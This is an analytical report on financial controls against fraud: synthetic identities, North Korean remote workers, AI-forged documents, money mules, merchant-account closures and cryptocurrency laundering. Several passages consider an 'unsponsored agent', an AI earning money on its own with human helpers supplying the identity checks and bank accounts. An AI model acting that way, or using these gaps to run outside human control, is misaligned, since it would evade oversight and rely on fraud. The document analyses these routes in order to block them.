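Repeated attempts also raise a criminal's chances. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success. NIST therefore requires providers to prevent rejected applicants from learning which of their details were correct, and recommends checking for many applications from one device. If a provider allows unlimited attempts, its false accept rate is a poor guide to how many criminals eventually get in.

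A laboratory test may also differ from real applications because DHS chose the fakes. Real forgers may be better or worse, and they can switch to another kind of fake once a system starts rejecting the first.

### Invented people

Criminals can invent a person instead of impersonating a real one. These synthetic identities often include some real data, such as a genuine Social Security number. The Federal Reserve gathered 12 fraud experts to agree on a definition because companies were using different ones and counting cases inconsistently. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud* defines the fraud as using "a combination of personally identifiable information" to "fabricate a person or entity" and commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. Companies don't have to use this definition, so estimates may still cover different things.

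The most important difference between a synthetic identity and a stolen one is that nobody complains. Someone whose card or name is stolen may notice a strange charge or a letter about a loan. With a synthetic identity, there is no such person to notice, and the owner of the real number may not look at their credit record for years. The lender gets no chargeback either, so it sees only a customer who has stopped paying.

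Synthetic identities take time to become valuable because lenders offer little credit to someone with no history. The invented person has to borrow small amounts and repay them, often for months, before a lender will offer enough to be worth stealing. In a hypothetical case where an identity takes ten months to mature and banks detect 10% of the remaining ones each month, only 35% survive. The criminal then has to create and maintain nearly three identities for each one that pays out. A check that catches few synthetic identities at the start can therefore still help if monitoring continues.

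Software could reduce the labour involved. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns that criminals can use AI to imitate ordinary spending on these accounts and adjust it after a fraud alert, but gives no figures on how long such accounts last. If the method works well, waiting ten months would take little more work than waiting one.

Matching an applicant against credit records is a weak defence against synthetic identities, because an invented person who has borrowed before is already in those records. A document check or selfie match helps more, but only if the lender requires one, and many credit applications have relied mostly on records.

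### How much synthetic identities cost

Estimates of losses from synthetic identities vary widely. The Federal Reserve's first paper on the subject put US lenders' losses at $6 billion in 2016 and the average unpaid balance at $15,000, according to Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge*. These figures imply about 400,000 accounts. The $6 billion estimate came from the consultancy Auriemma Group, which attributed about a fifth of lenders' credit losses to synthetic identities.

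In its 2022 guidance for banks, the Federal Reserve cited an estimate that US financial institutions lost $20 billion to synthetic identity fraud in 2020. The estimate came from FiVerity, a company that sells fraud-detection software. More recent reports put the losses at $30 billion to $35 billion. The difference isn't a reliable measure of growth, because the estimates come from different companies and may cover different kinds of institution.

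Another way to estimate the problem is to add up the credit that lenders have given to suspicious accounts. TransUnion, a credit bureau, put this at about $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, counting newly opened car loans, credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans that its model rated as likely to involve synthetic identities. This is the amount at risk, so actual losses on those accounts should be no larger, yet it is about a tenth of the largest loss estimates. Some of the gap comes from older accounts and other kinds of fraud that TransUnion left out. The rest must mean that its model misses many synthetic identities or that the loss estimates are too high, and there is no good way to tell which.

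All of these estimates are uncertain because, as the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* explains, lenders often record losses from synthetic identities as ordinary bad debts. An invented borrower who stops paying looks much like a real one who has lost their job, so each estimate depends on a guess about how many unpaid debts belonged to people who didn't exist.

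Lenders could improve on this by taking a random sample of unpaid accounts and trying to establish whether each borrower was real. If 30 of 1,000 borrowers turned out to be invented, the lender could estimate that about 3% of all its unpaid accounts were too. To estimate the money lost, it would need to weight the sample by value, because synthetic borrowers tend to run up large balances before they disappear.

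### North Korean workers at American companies

Employers also check identities, and North Korea has shown how often those checks fail. Its government sends skilled IT workers to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and takes much of their pay. The US Department of Justice has prosecuted several Americans who helped them. Its announcements in 2025 gave these totals:

| Case | Companies | Identities used | Period | Revenue |
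|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, sentenced in July | 311 | 68 | about 3 years, to October 2023 | more than $17 million |
| Indictment announced in June | more than 100 | more than 80 | 2021 to October 2024 | more than $5 million |
| Guilty pleas announced in November | more than 136 | more than 18 | several schemes | more than $2.2 million |

In Chapman's case, each stolen identity was used for an average of four or five jobs. An employer's background check confirms that the named person exists and has no criminal record, but it won't necessarily show that the same person has just started work somewhere else. It also can't show that someone else is at the keyboard.

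The workers depended heavily on people in the United States. Employers send new staff a laptop, and a request to ship it to North Korea or China would give the scheme away. Chapman received the laptops and kept them running in her home in Arizona, so the workers seemed to be there. Investigators seized more than 90 of the laptops in October 2023, and a judge later sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. The American helpers were the scheme's weakest point because police could find and arrest them.

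Most known cases came to light after the worker was hired. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in computer security, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a real American's identity and a photo altered with AI. The company caught him when its security software detected malware on his new laptop. In another case, the Justice Department alleged that workers stole cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 from employers.

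These cases can't give a pass rate, because nobody knows how many applications the workers made or how many are still employed. Someone who does the job and steals nothing gives the employer little reason to investigate. Some of the Americans whose identities the workers used ended up with false tax debts, which could take a year or more to surface. As with synthetic identities, the fraud can continue until someone notices a loss.

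The scheme is probably the closest human parallel to an unsponsored agent that earns money through remote work. Such an agent could do much of the work itself, but it would still need someone to appear on video, receive a laptop and be paid. The North Korean cases show that people will do this for money, and that one helper's arrest can end hundreds of jobs at once.

### AI-generated documents and faces

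Official bodies have become much more worried about forged images since 2025. Federal Reserve staff write that AI-generated selfies and videos can now pass identity checks for bank accounts and loans, and that AI can produce convincing licences, passports and utility bills. They also cite an outside report of an eightfold worldwide rise in synthetic identity fraud in 2025. Few crimes grow that fast in a year, so some of the rise may come from better detection or a change in what the report counted. The Federal Reserve staff don't give the share of AI-generated applications that succeed.

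In its 2025 guidelines, NIST concludes that every kind of remote identity check is in some way vulnerable to forged media, including video calls with trained staff. It is particularly concerned about forgeries that enter the system without passing through a real camera. Liveness tests make these attacks harder but can't stop all of them. NIST requires providers to check that pictures come from a genuine camera and to look for signs of forgery. During video calls, staff must also ask applicants to do something unpredictable.

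The cost of each attempt matters as well as the pass rate. If AI cuts the cost of a convincing document from $20 to $1 and the check still accepts 1%, the average cost of an accepted application falls from $2,000 to $100, while the check's published error rate would not change. A provider can offset this by limiting the number of attempts, but only if it can tell which attempts come from the same person.

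Public evidence on how often AI forgeries pass is still scarce. Ngan and colleagues excluded images that bypass the camera from their 2023 test. NIST now requires providers to test their software on known forgeries and record how many it misses, but providers only have to share the results with client organisations that ask for them. Some measurements may therefore exist but not be public.

The best public evidence comes from outside banking. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested the age checks that European adult websites use and found that no provider withstood every type of attack. That finding doesn't show what share of attempts would succeed. Age-check providers also have less reason to be strict than banks, since they don't lose loan money when they wrongly admit a teenager.

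DHS could measure how often identity checks accept AI forgeries by including such forgeries in its existing tests. It would need to submit a fixed number to each system, publish the share accepted, and repeat this every few months with newer forgeries. A single result would go out of date quickly because forgery tools improve and attackers can choose when to apply.

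## Mule accounts and moving the money

A forged document or a stolen password can get a criminal into a bank account, but the bank can trace a transfer out and often reverse it. To keep the money, the criminal has to pass it through an account whose owner will take the loss. This is usually a mule account, which belongs to a real person who receives criminal money and sends it on. Some mules know the money is criminal, and others believe they are doing a legitimate job.

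### Why a stolen password isn't enough

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, by two Microsoft researchers (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), argues that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. A US rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, customers could send their savings to an account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't afford to offer refunds if this were easy.

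Banks ask for more proof of identity when they can't reverse a payment. A customer has to show ID and sign for a cashier's cheque. To withdraw cash from a machine, the customer needs a card and a PIN and has to stand in front of a camera.

A mule gets the thief around this by accepting a transfer that the bank can reverse and then making one that it can't. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards the rest:

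| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the bank refunds the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief gains exactly what the mule loses. If the mule can't repay the money, one of the banks has to absorb the debt.

Taking small sums in the hope that nobody notices doesn't work either. Stealing $10,000 in steps of $10 takes 1,000 transfers. Even if the owner had only a 0.07% chance of noticing each transfer, they would have about a 50% chance of noticing at least one.

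Banks recovered a lot of stolen money at the time. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, in which banks blocked or reversed between 68% and 100% of the transfers, saving about $4.0 million of $5.0 million in total. Five cases that a journalist chose to write about aren't enough to establish a normal recovery rate, but they show that getting into an account was often easier than getting the money out.

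### Are mules the bottleneck?

Each theft needs both a way into an account and a mule to receive the money, so whichever is scarcer limits how much criminals can steal. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) identified mule recruitment as the limiting factor.

The evidence that stolen passwords are plentiful is good. Researchers studying a single botnet, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen banking credentials in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer of a little under $10,000. Criminals would therefore have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use every credential that botnet collected. If every account had held enough money for such a transfer, they would have stolen about $3 billion a year, compared with the roughly $40 million a year that traditional bank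 robbers took in the US.

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Even if there were only 100, preventing half of all password thefts would still leave 50 per mule. Criminals could steal almost as much as before, losing only a little because they would have fewer rich accounts to choose from. Losing half their mules would cut their income by about half.

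Florêncio and Herley also note that sellers of stolen credentials typically asked for no more than 5% of the money in an account, which makes little sense if emptying it is easy. But these were asking prices on anonymous forums, and Florêncio and Herley warn that nobody had seen a sale go through.

According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley had limited their argument to US consumers and acknowledged that Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Krebs's objection is relevant to who loses the money, but thieves who stole from businesses also needed mules.

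A bigger weakness is that Florêncio and Herley name two possible bottlenecks, mule recruitment and the banks' own fraud detection, and their evidence can't distinguish between them. The evidence supports the claim that passwords are not the bottleneck better than the claim that mules are.

### Instant payments

Reversing a transfer depends on acting before the money moves on. The UK's Faster Payments system, launched in 2008, moves up to £1 million between bank accounts almost instantly. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. They measured how quickly incoming money left again:

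| Time since the money arrived | Share gone | Share a recall could still find there |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 53% | 47% |
| 24 hours | more than 85% | less than 15% |

Someone who realises the next morning that they have been cheated will usually be too late to recover the money from the first account. Some of it may still be in the banking system, because 57% of the payments out of these accounts were Faster Payments to other accounts. The next bank could freeze that money, but a recall would have to catch up with it as it moved between banks. Debit card spending made up nearly a fifth of the outgoing payments and cash withdrawals a tenth, and both are harder to reverse. Lloyds funded the research and all the data come from that bank, so other banks' figures may differ.

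Instant payments suit authorised fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, so the criminal doesn't need a stolen password. According to the consumer group Which?, UK victims lost £576.4 million in 248,070 such cases in 2025. Florêncio and Herley's argument doesn't cover authorised fraud, but the criminal still needs an account to receive the payment, which supports their view that mules matter more than passwords.

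However, since October 2024, banks and payment companies in the UK have had to refund most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 each. By the end of 2025 they had reimbursed 89% of eligible losses. Florêncio and Herley reasoned that banks promise refunds only when they can reverse the payment, but UK law now requires refunds even when the money has gone. This gives the industry a strong reason to find mules, though it also makes it more tempting for customers to send money to a friend and claim to be a victim.

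### How banks look for mules

Checks at account opening miss many mules because the applicant is a real person using their own name. About 60% of the known mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and 20% were more than five years old. Banks therefore have to watch how customers use their accounts. Warning signs include a large payment into a dormant account, money that leaves within minutes of arriving, and one device that controls several customers' accounts.

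In *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial companies, reviewed how they monitor accounts for mules. Some companies concentrated on outgoing payments and so probably found mules only after the money had left. Others took too long to update their rules after spotting a new pattern. Software that learns each customer's normal behaviour worked less well for new customers, who have no history to learn from.

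Watching incoming payments gives a bank more time, but it produces many false alarms. People and businesses made 5.09 billion Faster Payments in 2024. If banks' software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have to check about 5 million legitimate payments a year, or roughly 20 for each case of authorised fraud reported in 2025. This helps explain why some companies investigate only alerts above a certain value, though the FCA thought some had set the threshold badly.

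Banks that belong to Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention service, can also warn each other by recording confirmed mules in its National Fraud Database. The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) reports that 25 companies removed 194,084 customers as mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. A bank that checked the database would therefore not have learned of about 122,000 of these removals.

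Some of these omissions were justified, because companies may report only customers who knew that the money was, or might be, criminal. But the FCA disagreed with the decision not to report in nearly a third of the cases it examined. One company reported 6% of the mules it removed, while others reported more than 66%.

The FCA also found that only one company checked existing customers against the database in real time. Another missed a warning about one of its customers for more than two years. Most companies investigated accounts that received money directly from a victim, but were less likely to act when the money had already passed through another mule.

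### What the mule counts leave out

| Source | Period | Mules counted |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, 25 companies | January 2022 to September 2023 | 194,084 |
| FCA, 35 companies | Year covered by the 2025/26 annual report | 222,173 |
| Cifas | 2022 | more than 39,000 |
| Cifas | 2025 | more than 22,000 |
| Cifas | January to June 2026 | more than 13,000 |

The FCA's (2026) annual figure of 222,173 was 4.4% higher than the year before. The FCA attributes the rise both to a growing problem and to companies doing more about it, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed. Companies have become much more willing to drop customers in general. According to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), they ended 45,091 customer relationships over financial crime in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25. Some of those customers were presumably innocent, but the totals don't show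 how many.

The Cifas figures are even harder to interpret. In Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), mule cases rose 69% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. That puts the first half of 2025 at about 7,700 cases. If the total for 2025 was about 22,000, as Biometric Update reports, the second half had around 14,300, slightly more than the first half of 2026, so the rise may have ended before 2026 began. Cifas also introduced a new category for mules in 2025, and some of the increase could come from members learning to use it. Filings fell 17% in the first half of 2025, but analysts quoted in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* warned against reading that as a real decline.

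These counts exclude uncaught mules, and a person removed by three banks may appear three times. They also don't show how long each account was active before the bank closed it. Little's law implies that about 18,000 of the accounts behind the FCA's latest figure were active at any one time if the average was 30 days, and about 222,000 if it was a year. Banks could find the average by measuring the time from the first reported fraudulent payment into each account to the day they closed it.

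Even so, the counts weaken the argument that mules are the bottleneck. Florêncio and Herley found it hard to imagine criminals recruiting about 300,000 mules a year to exploit a single botnet. Companies in the UK alone now remove more than 200,000 a year. Mules may still limit how much criminals can steal, but the limit is much higher than it looked in 2011.

### Closing merchant accounts

To accept cards, criminals who sell things need a different kind of account, a merchant account with a bank that will process the payments. In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues studied websites that advertised medicines, replica watches and counterfeit software through spam. They made 76 card purchases over three months and worked with the bank that issued the cards to see which banks received the money. Three banks processed payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

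Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. It cautioned that closing them wouldn't end spam because spammers had recovered from heavy blows before. Spammers did recover that February, when six large online pharmacy networks moved together from one Azerbaijani bank to another.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested whether closing merchant accounts hurt the sellers. They followed 25 sales networks for medicines and 15 for software over two years, and completed 429 purchases through 30 banks. During that time, brand owners began buying fakes of their own products and reporting the sellers to the card networks, which identified the bank and told it to act or face fines.

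Nearly all the merchant accounts that brand owners complained about disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues compared what sellers did after losing these accounts with what they did after losing accounts for other reasons:

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
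| No further purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share that stopped selling was only three percentage points higher than without a complaint, a difference that could easily be chance among 48 accounts. Complaints seem to have hurt software sellers more. No further purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 cases without one. For medicines, that share was lower with a complaint than without.

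The numbers for software are small, but other evidence supports them. In November 2011, one network told its spammers that it was closing until it found another bank, and a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software networks had shut. McCoy and colleagues credit the software company behind the campaign with pursuing every seller and every replacement account. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable.

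Moving to a new bank is expensive even for a seller who stays in business. A spammer can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller with $1 million in monthly sales would have $300,000 to $600,000 at stake when an account closed, while the brand owner's test purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

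As sellers adapted, the share of pharmacy payments carrying a false business category rose from about 10% to around 70% over the course of the study. Some sellers tried to screen out test buyers by asking for identity documents, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. A few sellers switched to PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a later talk by McCoy, describes criminal payment processors that had built systems to block test purchases and let genuine orders through.

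### Cutting off payment instead of access

Closing a merchant account cost criminals far more than closing most other accounts. Losing one could cost a seller hundreds of thousands of dollars, while fake Twitter accounts still sold for about 4 cents each after the company's mass suspension. Where criminals depend on a bank with few substitutes, cutting off payment is probably a better use of defenders' effort than closing other accounts.

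The results apply less well to mules. Only a few dozen banks were willing to serve the spam sellers, so a persistent brand owner could pursue them all. There are hundreds of thousands of mules, each easy to replace. A bank also can't find a mule by making a test purchase, and may learn of one only when a victim complains. The companies that receive money from mules are a more promising target. One company received 20% of the value of Faster Payments leaving the Lloyds mule accounts, and Westmore and Owen suspect that criminals favour newer payment companies because their controls are weaker.

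Cutting off payment can also hurt lawful businesses. Many banks refuse whole categories of risky customers, such as pornography and multi-level marketing companies, and heavier fines would give them more reason to do so.

An unsponsored agent selling lawful work would be harder to stop with this approach than the spam sellers. No brand owner would have grounds to complain about its blog posts, so a bank would have to notice that the account holder was not doing the work. But the agent would still need a person to hold the account. The agent that earned $200 a week from blog posts had $32 left after paying for its model. At the 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's example, it would pay $20 of that to its mule.

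## Cryptocurrency exchanges and illicit funds

Someone who takes payment in cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule account to receive it. Anyone can create an address without showing identification. An address works a little like an account number, and whoever holds its secret key can spend the coins there. Each cryptocurrency keeps a public record of transfers called a blockchain, which for most coins shows addresses and amounts but no names. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it. However, most landlords and shops deal in ordinary money, so criminals paid in coins often have to convert them.

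### Where identity enters

People usually convert coins at an exchange, a company that swaps them for bank money or other coins. An exchange that follows the rules checks a new customer's identity, often with the kind of document and selfie check that online banks use. It then pays out to a bank account, whose owner the bank has also checked. Most exchanges also hold their customers' coins, which lets them freeze the coins. Customers can avoid this by moving their coins to an unhosted wallet, for which only they hold the key.

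Some coins can be frozen even there. A stablecoin's issuer tries to keep the coin's price equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Many of these issuers can freeze their coins at any address. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer who could do this.

Exchanges must also follow the Travel Rule, which requires them to collect the names of the sender and recipient of a transfer and pass them on to the company at the other end. The rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its effect depends on the kind of transfer:

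| Transfer | Who knows the parties' identities |
|---|---|
| Coins to bank money at an exchange | The exchange and the bank |
| One exchange to another | Both exchanges, if they follow the Travel Rule |
| Exchange to unhosted wallet | The exchange knows its own customer |
| One unhosted wallet to another | No company |

FATF (2026) acknowledges that transfers between unhosted wallets fall outside its rules because no company is involved to apply them. A criminal or an AI agent could earn coins and spend them with people who accept coins, and might never face an identity check, because the check happens only when coins are converted at an exchange.

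### How analysts find out who owns an address

Companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell software that traces coins. Their analysts start with addresses whose owners they know from court cases, sanctions lists, victims' reports or leaks. TRM, for example, used leaked internal messages from a Russian payment network to identify many of the network's addresses.

The analysts then look for other addresses with the same owner. If several addresses jointly fund one transfer, one person or company probably holds all their keys. Chainalysis's Jacqueline Burns Koven told a US Senate committee that identifying one payment to a scam can lead to hundreds of other victims' payments (Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

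Analysts estimate illicit flows by adding up the value that criminal addresses received, excluding transfers between addresses with the same owner. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) also excludes laundering, so that it counts criminals' income once rather than each time the money moves. TRM's total leaves out a drug dealer's cash sales even if the dealer later buys coins with the money, because the purchase looks like any other.

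Both companies call their totals lower bounds because analysts haven't yet identified every criminal address. But the totals could also include money that isn't criminal. Since 2024, Chainalysis has counted some addresses that it only suspects are criminal, and an address that belongs to a criminal business may also receive lawful payments. TRM reports that one Cambodian financial group received more than $39.6 billion in 2025, while authorities cited by FATF found that it had laundered at least $4 billion in the three and a half years to January 2025. The periods differ, but the tenfold gap shows how much a total can change depending on whether analysts count everything a group receives or only what investigators can tie to crimes.

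### Totals that keep growing

Analysts keep finding criminal addresses long after a year ends, so that year's total keeps rising. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) gives the company's revised total for 2023, and Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025 as Nation States* gives Chainalysis's revised total for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports TRM's first two figures for 2023.

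| Company | Year of the crimes | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| Chainalysis | 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion |
| TRM | 2023 | $34.8 billion | more than $58 billion, then $73.3 billion |

These revisions can reverse a trend. When Chainalysis first published its 2024 figure, illicit flows seemed to have fallen from $46.1 billion to $40.9 billion. The company warned that the fall would probably disappear and suggested that the 2024 total could pass $51 billion, based on its average revision of 25%. The actual revision to the 2024 figure was 40%.

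The newest totals are for 2025. Chainalysis's figures are cited as reported in Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026) and Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026).

| | Chainalysis | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit flows in 2025 | at least $154 billion | $158 billion |
| Increase since 2024 | 162% | nearly 145% |
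| Share of transaction volume | less than 1% | 1.2% |
| Received by sanctioned entities | at least $104 billion | $93 billion |

Chainalysis raised its 2023 total by 90%. If it raises its 2025 total by between 25% and 90%, the new total will be between about $190 billion and $290 billion.

The two totals are only $4 billion apart, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both companies rely on the same public sanctions lists. Sanctions also explain most of the increase. Chainalysis's figures imply that sanctioned entities received about $13 billion in 2024. Other illicit recipients received about $45 billion that year and about $50 billion in 2025, so flows unrelated to sanctions grew by only around a tenth.

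A government can add billions to the total by sanctioning a large company, even if the company's customers behave as before. One stablecoin pegged to the Russian rouble accounts for $72 billion of TRM's total for 2025. TRM thinks that about a third of that coin's trading volume was fake trading meant to make it look popular, and that some of the rest was ordinary business by sanctioned Russians. Without this coin, the total would be $86 billion, still a third more than in 2024.

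The illicit share of cryptocurrency activity depends on the total that analysts compare illicit flows with. TRM excludes trades that only inflate volume, which makes the share larger. It also compares illicit flows with the money that leaves exchanges and similar companies, and by that measure the 2025 share was 2.7% instead of 1.2%. Transparency International U.S. (2026) calls such estimates "directional rather than definitive", which seems fair.

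Sources differ on which coins criminals use most. Stablecoins made up 84% of the illicit volume Chainalysis counted for 2025. But *Crypto asset misuse in financial crime* (2026), by Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit (CRF), found that bitcoin and ether still dominated the reports of suspicious activity the unit analysed. Exchanges and similar companies filed most of those, so the reports mainly cover activity that reached these companies. Chainalysis's figure also includes transfers that never pass through an exchange.

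### Why academic estimates differ so much

Academic estimates of how much bitcoin activity is illegal differ much more than the companies' totals do. *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) linked 46% of bitcoin transactions to illegal activity, worth about $76 billion a year. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of volume.

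Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The 46% is a share of the number of transactions. Foley and colleagues' share by value was 23%, because illegal payments were smaller than average. Their data also end in April 2017, while Makarov and Schoar's continue into 2021, by which time far more people were trading bitcoin as an investment. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share fell as mainstream interest grew.

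The most important difference between the two studies is how they treat unidentified users. Foley and colleagues started with users they could link to crime through police seizures, illegal online markets and forum posts. They then estimated how many other users were involved with two statistical methods, one based on who traded with whom and the other on how users behaved. Makarov and Schoar mostly counted volume they could trace to known entities. An unidentified drug buyer could therefore count as a criminal in the first study but not in the second.

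In Makarov and Schoar's data, the illegal share of bitcoin volume depends heavily on how unidentified activity is classified. They traced about 75% of genuine volume, which excludes transfers people make to themselves, to exchanges and similar businesses. Roughly 22% was neither exchange business nor identified crime. The illegal share would be about 25% if all of that were criminal, close to Foley and colleagues' 23%, and below 3% if none of it were.

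The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for recent years, since trading now makes up so much of the volume. But it is a minimum for the same reason as the companies' totals, and some criminal money also passes through the exchanges that make up the 75%.

Neither study measures how well exchange checks work. Someone who buys drugs with bitcoin adds to the illegal share even if the seller never converts the coins. A fall in the share could mean that the checks drove criminals away, or only that more investors arrived.

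### Which countries enforce the checks

How strict an exchange's checks are depends on its government. Of the 109 governments that answered FATF's question on the Travel Rule for its July 2026 review, 91 had passed a law to implement the rule, up from 85 of 117 the year before. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other action against a company over it. (FATF's summary describes this as "almost half", but the detailed count is 60%.) The other 36 had enforced the rule in some way. They make up about 18% of the 205 countries in FATF's network, though a few of the rest ban cryptocurrency companies altogether.

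Governments supplied these answers themselves, and FATF didn't verify them. By April 2026, outside assessors had rated 149 countries and found only 52 of them compliant or largely compliant with FATF's standard on cryptocurrency. They judged licensing requirements satisfactory in 40% of countries, whereas 73% of the governments that answered FATF's licensing question said they required a licence.

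Counting countries may make enforcement look weaker than it is. According to FATF, the countries whose cryptocurrency sectors it monitors most closely account for about 97% of the global market, so a few dozen active regulators could cover most of the trade. But criminals can choose among exchanges, so strict rules at most exchanges help little if a lax one accepts the same coins and can pay money into a bank account.

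Some large exchanges also failed to run the checks for years. Binance, the world's largest, pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The US Department of Justice said Binance had let many customers open accounts with only an email address until August 2021. OKX, another large exchange, pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

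Results from those years can't show how well identity checks work at exchanges, because many customers weren't checked. The penalties came years after the failures, when the money had already gone through, but they gave other exchanges a strong reason to check their customers.

### What it costs to avoid an exchange

Coins with a criminal history are sometimes worth less than clean ones, as we would expect if exchange checks slow criminals. In a chapter republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis describes sellers who openly offer stolen and scammed coins, sometimes at 10% to 20% below the market price. Sellers would accept that only if they expected to lose more by converting the coins themselves, through a freeze, fees or the risk of arrest. Buyers must expect to lose less than the discount.

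The discount is a rough measure of what the checks cost a criminal. At 10%, it matches the commission a mule took in Florêncio and Herley's example of a stolen bank transfer. A thief who paid nothing for the coins can easily bear that loss, though it would ruin a business with thin margins. These are advertised prices for the most obviously criminal coins, so a criminal whose coins nobody has traced yet should lose less.

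Criminals can also delay cashing out. Those who extort money with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files, received about $814 million in 2024. Chainalysis found that they were keeping more of their money in cryptocurrency than ever and attributed this to fear of law enforcement, but Bitcoin's price also more than doubled that year, which gave them another reason to hold it. They still sent 39% of their money to exchanges that hold customers' funds, slightly more than the average of 37% since 2020. If stricter checks had made those exchanges much harder to use, that share should have fallen.

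Exchanges remain the main destination for scammers' money, but their share has declined, while Chinese-language laundering networks have grown to handle more than 10% of the proceeds of long-running investment scams. Chainalysis suggests that criminals may be avoiding exchanges because exchanges can freeze funds. TRM found a similar shift among sanctioned entities, whose flows to and from exchanges fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, their flows involving high-risk services, services without identity checks and decentralised services rose by more than 200%. TRM gives no starting amounts, so it isn't clear how much of the money moved from exchanges to these other services.

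Burns Koven argues that US rules must be working, because scammers launder most of their money through companies abroad. That is possible, but many scammers work from Southeast Asia and might cash out there anyway.

Chainalysis estimates that laundering on blockchains grew from $10 billion in 2020 to more than $82 billion in 2025. Some of that rise comes from better detection and from cryptocurrency's general growth. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that exchange checks have largely stopped laundering.

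The trade is also concentrated. The Cambodian group's $39.6 billion equals a quarter of TRM's total for 2025. The few large services should make good targets, as the few banks that served spam sellers did, but criminals seem to replace these services faster. Spam sellers could need weeks to find a new bank. When the US action cut the Cambodian group off from the American financial system, it effectively shut down the group's marketplace for criminal services, but many vendors advertised elsewhere. After police acted against a Russian exchange in March 2025, its channels on a messaging app quickly began promoting a successor, and customers' assets moved there.

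Blockchain records are permanent, so an exchange can measure how well it stopped criminal funds in the past. It could check all its deposits from 2023 against today's longer list of criminal addresses and count how many of the matching deposits it had stopped at the time. If it had received $50 million from addresses now known to be criminal and frozen $5 million, 90% got through by value. The estimate would miss criminals who are still unidentified, but it would improve each year. Banks can't do the same for the card payments they refuse.

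### Freezing stablecoins

Criminals favour stablecoins even though issuers can freeze many of them. Chainalysis wrote in 2025 that freezing "can make stablecoins a poor tool" for criminals, yet the stablecoin share of illicit volume rose from 63% in its 2024 figures to 84% in 2025. The rouble coin, which sanctioned Russians use to get around Western controls, inflates the 2025 figure. But even without that coin, TRM's numbers imply that stablecoins made up almost 80% of what sanctioned entities received.

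Criminals evidently think a steady price and a large market are worth the risk of a freeze, and the known freezes suggest that risk is small. One issuer froze more than $29 million belonging to the Cambodian group, less than 1% of the $4 billion the group is known to have laundered.

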